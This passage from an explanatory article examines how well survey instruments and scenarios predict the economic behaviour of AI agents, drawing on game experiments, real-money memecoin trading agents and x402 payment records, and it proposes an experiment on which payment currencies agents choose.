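- In the common-pool game, both players draw on a shared resource that can run out.

Each game also had an environmental outcome that counted for neither player's earnings. This allowed the researchers to describe choices in the games and the instruments with one formula. Leaving out a constant scale, it is

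$$U=m\left[(1-a)X+aY\right]-q\,|X-Y|+eE$$

Here $X$ is the model's own payoff, $Y$ the partner's and $E$ the environmental outcome. The weights $m$, $q$ and $e$ measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and $a$ is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. A completely selfish model has $a=0$, and one that cares equally about both payoffs has $a=0.5$.

A selfish move doesn't prove selfish values, because the model may have failed to think ahead or picked at random. The choice rule allows for this. If a model has $n$ possible actions, it takes action $i$ with probability

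$$P(i)=(1-\epsilon)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(i)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(i)\right]+\frac{\epsilon}{n}$$

The lapse rate $\epsilon$ is how often the model picks at random, ignoring value altogether. Otherwise it plans over all the remaining rounds or, with probability $\omega$, looks only one round ahead. Both $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{one}}$ are softmax formulas:

$$p(i)=\frac{e^{\kappa Q_i+bR_i}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa Q_j+bR_j}}$$

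$Q_i$ is the value of the action under that kind of planning, with later rounds discounted in the full version. As before, $\kappa$ sets how closely choices follow value. $R_i$ is 1 if the action repeats the previous one and 0 otherwise, so $b$ measures how strongly habit affects choices. The instruments involve single decisions, so planning and habit play no part, leaving the softmax formula and the lapses.

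Errors that persist however bad the worse option becomes are evidence of lapses rather than imprecise choices. Suppose a model has two options and a lapse rate of 10%. If the softmax formula gives the better option an 80% chance of being chosen, lapses reduce this to 77%. If the gap in value is so large that the formula gives 99.9%, lapses still reduce it to about 95%. Abels and colleagues caution that fitting everything together doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate preferences from mistakes.

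The instruments and the games gave different results when the models had no instructions about what to value. All three models weighted their own payoff and the partner's about equally on the instruments, but their weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero in every game. The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games. Poor planning can't explain the whole gap, because the values fitted to the instruments underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

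Part of the gap may come from what the tasks describe. Some instruments involve real environmental causes, while the games represent the environment in abstract units. A model could reasonably pay to retire a carbon permit and ignore a number called an environmental outcome. Each game also had only one description, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the wording mattered.

The instruments and the games agreed better when the models had personas that specified what to value. Fitted weights then correlated with the intended ones at 0.83 on the instruments and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. But models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.95 on the instruments and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

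When agents had personas, their play in one game also helped predict their play in another. In most comparisons, a model fitted to one game predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming the agent would follow its persona perfectly. But the researchers tested this transfer with personas, whereas the instruments' failed predictions came from tests without them, so the two results aren't entirely comparable. When both used the same personas, weights from another game usually matched better than weights from the instruments, especially for money and the environment.

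This is a reason to test a model on something close to its eventual task. Answering a question about how an agent would store its savings is very different from the work of an agent that buys data, and even the games were played for imaginary tokens.

### Trading agents with real money

For 21 days, 3,505 agents in DX Terminal Pro traded with their users' real money, deposited as ether. They bought and sold 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes. The users could set a strategy but couldn't pick trades. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which their own company built, in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. Every agent ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B. Several times an hour, software assembled a prompt from the user's settings, the market and the agent's holdings, and the model had to buy, sell or wait.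 Other software checked each order before it went through.

The market periodically eliminated the smallest coin and compensated its holders from a reserve. In tests before the launch, the original prompt emphasised the falling price, so agents treated the elimination as a disaster and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. After the developers rewrote this part of the prompt to explain the compensation first, the share of capital that agents had invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0% in the affected test population.

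Qwen might have seemed a cautious investor from the first figure alone, but the same model seemed much bolder after the rewrite. The rewrite corrected a misunderstanding, so the change was sensible, but it still means that neither percentage measures the model alone.

Smaller edits also had large effects. When the developers moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of the model's written reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. The same revision added minimum rates at which agents should wait, meant as loose guidance. The model treated these numbers as targets, and agents on the most active trading setting traded less than those on a middle setting.

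The users' settings mattered even more. In the live event, agents on the lowest setting for trade size spent about 2% of their available ether per purchase, and those on the highest spent about 95%.

Barton and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on the whole system around the model. Their strongest evidence comes from the prompt comparisons, in which they replayed the same market situations. The live event used only one model, so it can't show how much another model would have changed the results. To attribute an allocation to a model, a researcher would have to run several models in each of several versions of the software. Suppose a second model had invested 60% under both prompts. It would have invested more than Qwen under the first prompt and less under the second, so which model takes more risk would depend on the prompt.

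The model does have some influence on what agents trade. In a related test, the company replayed trading situations in 18,560 calls, rotating 383 coin names among the market data. Models chose coins with animal names more often, even when their explanations cited only market data. Because the names were assigned at random, this is better evidence of a leaning in the model than any total from the live event.

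The event also provides no evidence about which money agents prefer. Users deposited ether, and the agents could trade it only for the 12 coins, so an agent that held ether hadn't chosen it over dollars.

### What payment records show

Agents that pay for things leave records, the best known of which come from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request. The seller's server replies to a request with a price, the buyer's software signs a payment, and a company called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network fee.

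In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, or roughly 26 cents each. But any script can use x402, and its payments look the same on the blockchain as an agent's. Hodge first removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, leaving $25.62 million.

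Hodge then applied two tests to identify agents. The looser one accepted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter one also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers that passed the stricter test accounted for 0.6% of the remaining money, about $150,000, and those that passed the looser test accounted for 7.5%, about $1.9 million. The true figure could lie outside this range, because an agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price fails both tests and a script with varying payments can pass the looser one.

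An academic study, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also found that the headline figures overstate real commerce. Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million x402 settlements worth $44.1 million on Base, one of the blockchains that Hodge covered. They classed 21.2% of the settlements as fictitious because the money returned to its source or never left a closed group. Another 63.8% took place between linked wallets. At most $20.3 million could have been independent trade, and only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service they could name. Inflating the count costs little, since they estimate that network fees for all 136.7 million settlements were about $356,000, which the facilitators paid. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted volume of about $15.0 million since May 2025.

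These records match one result from the scenarios, but agents had little choice of currency. Models mostly chose stablecoins for payments in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's study, and Hodge found that 99.6% of the money on x402 moved in the stablecoin USDC. Nearly every seller in the protocol's catalogue asks for USDC, and *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) notes that it is the default in the standard x402 setup. An agent that preferred Bitcoin would usually have had to pay in USDC or go without the service.

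If the developer supplies only one payment method, then

$$P(\text{pays in USDC}\mid\text{prefers USDC})=P(\text{pays in USDC}\mid\text{prefers Bitcoin})=1$$

for every purchase the agent completes. Because the payment is equally likely under both preferences, it is no evidence for either. The same reasoning protects the institute's forecast of demand for Bitcoin infrastructure from being refuted by these records, but it also leaves the forecast without support from them.

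### An experiment that would test prediction

A direct test needs an agent that can pay in more than one way, which existing technology allows. Stripe and Tempo, two payment companies, have a protocol called MPP for payments between machines. According to Dune, a blockchain data company, Visa has contributed a version for cards, and Lightspark has contributed one for Lightning, a network for small, fast Bitcoin payments.

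The researchers could ask an agent to write a market report using data from paid services. They would run the services themselves so that each one accepted a card, USDC and Bitcoin at the same price. The agent would start with equal amounts in all three and a total budget just large enough to finish the report. Real fees would come out of that budget, so an expensive payment method could leave the report incomplete. The choice would therefore affect the task whether or not the model cares about money. The researchers would describe the report in the instructions without mentioning the comparison of currencies, which would make the purpose of the test harder to detect.

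Before the agent started, the researchers would put the usual scenarios to the same version of the model, both as open questions and as menus, and publish a forecast of how it would pay. They would then vary the fees at random from purchase to purchase, along with the order in which the software lists the payment methods and which one, if any, it marks as the default. For two of the methods, a simple description of the choices is

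$$\ln\frac{P(\text{USDC})}{P(\text{Bitcoin})}=c-\kappa\,(f_U-f_B)$$

where $f_U$ and $f_B$ are the fees in cents, $c$ is the leaning towards USDC when the fees are equal, and $\kappa$ is the agent's sensitivity to a one-cent difference. The agent is indifferent when USDC costs $c/\kappa$ cents more. Suppose it pays in USDC 80% of the time at equal fees, so that $c$ is about 1.4. If $\kappa$ is 0.7, it would pay two cents extra to use USDC. If $\kappa$ is 14, it would pay only a tenth of a cent. The 80% share alone, which is what a scenario reports, can't distinguish a preference worth paying for from a way of breaking ties.

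The forecast from the scenarios would have to be more accurate than simple rules such as "the agent pays by the cheapest method" and "the agent uses the default". If the agent picked the cheapest method 95% of the time, a forecast that it would use stablecoins for 70% of payments would add very little to the first rule, even if the forecast turned out to be correct.

A second stage could test saving, the use for which the models favoured Bitcoin most strongly in the scenarios. After the first report, the agent would choose how to hold a reserve for another report due a month later. It could convert the money at real exchange rates, and if the reserve lost value, the agent would have less to spend on the second report. The researchers would need to repeat this over many months, or a single rise or fall in Bitcoin's price could determine every agent's results.

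To test this, researchers would run at least two models, each in two versions of the surrounding software: one with only the task and the payment tools, and one that also includes ordinary company rules, such as keeping receipts and avoiding volatile currencies. If the scenarios predicted payments only in the first version, they would have measured a real default that a few lines of company policy can override. If the scenarios failed to predict payments in either version, the models' answers would be a poor guide to spending even where the agent was free to choose.
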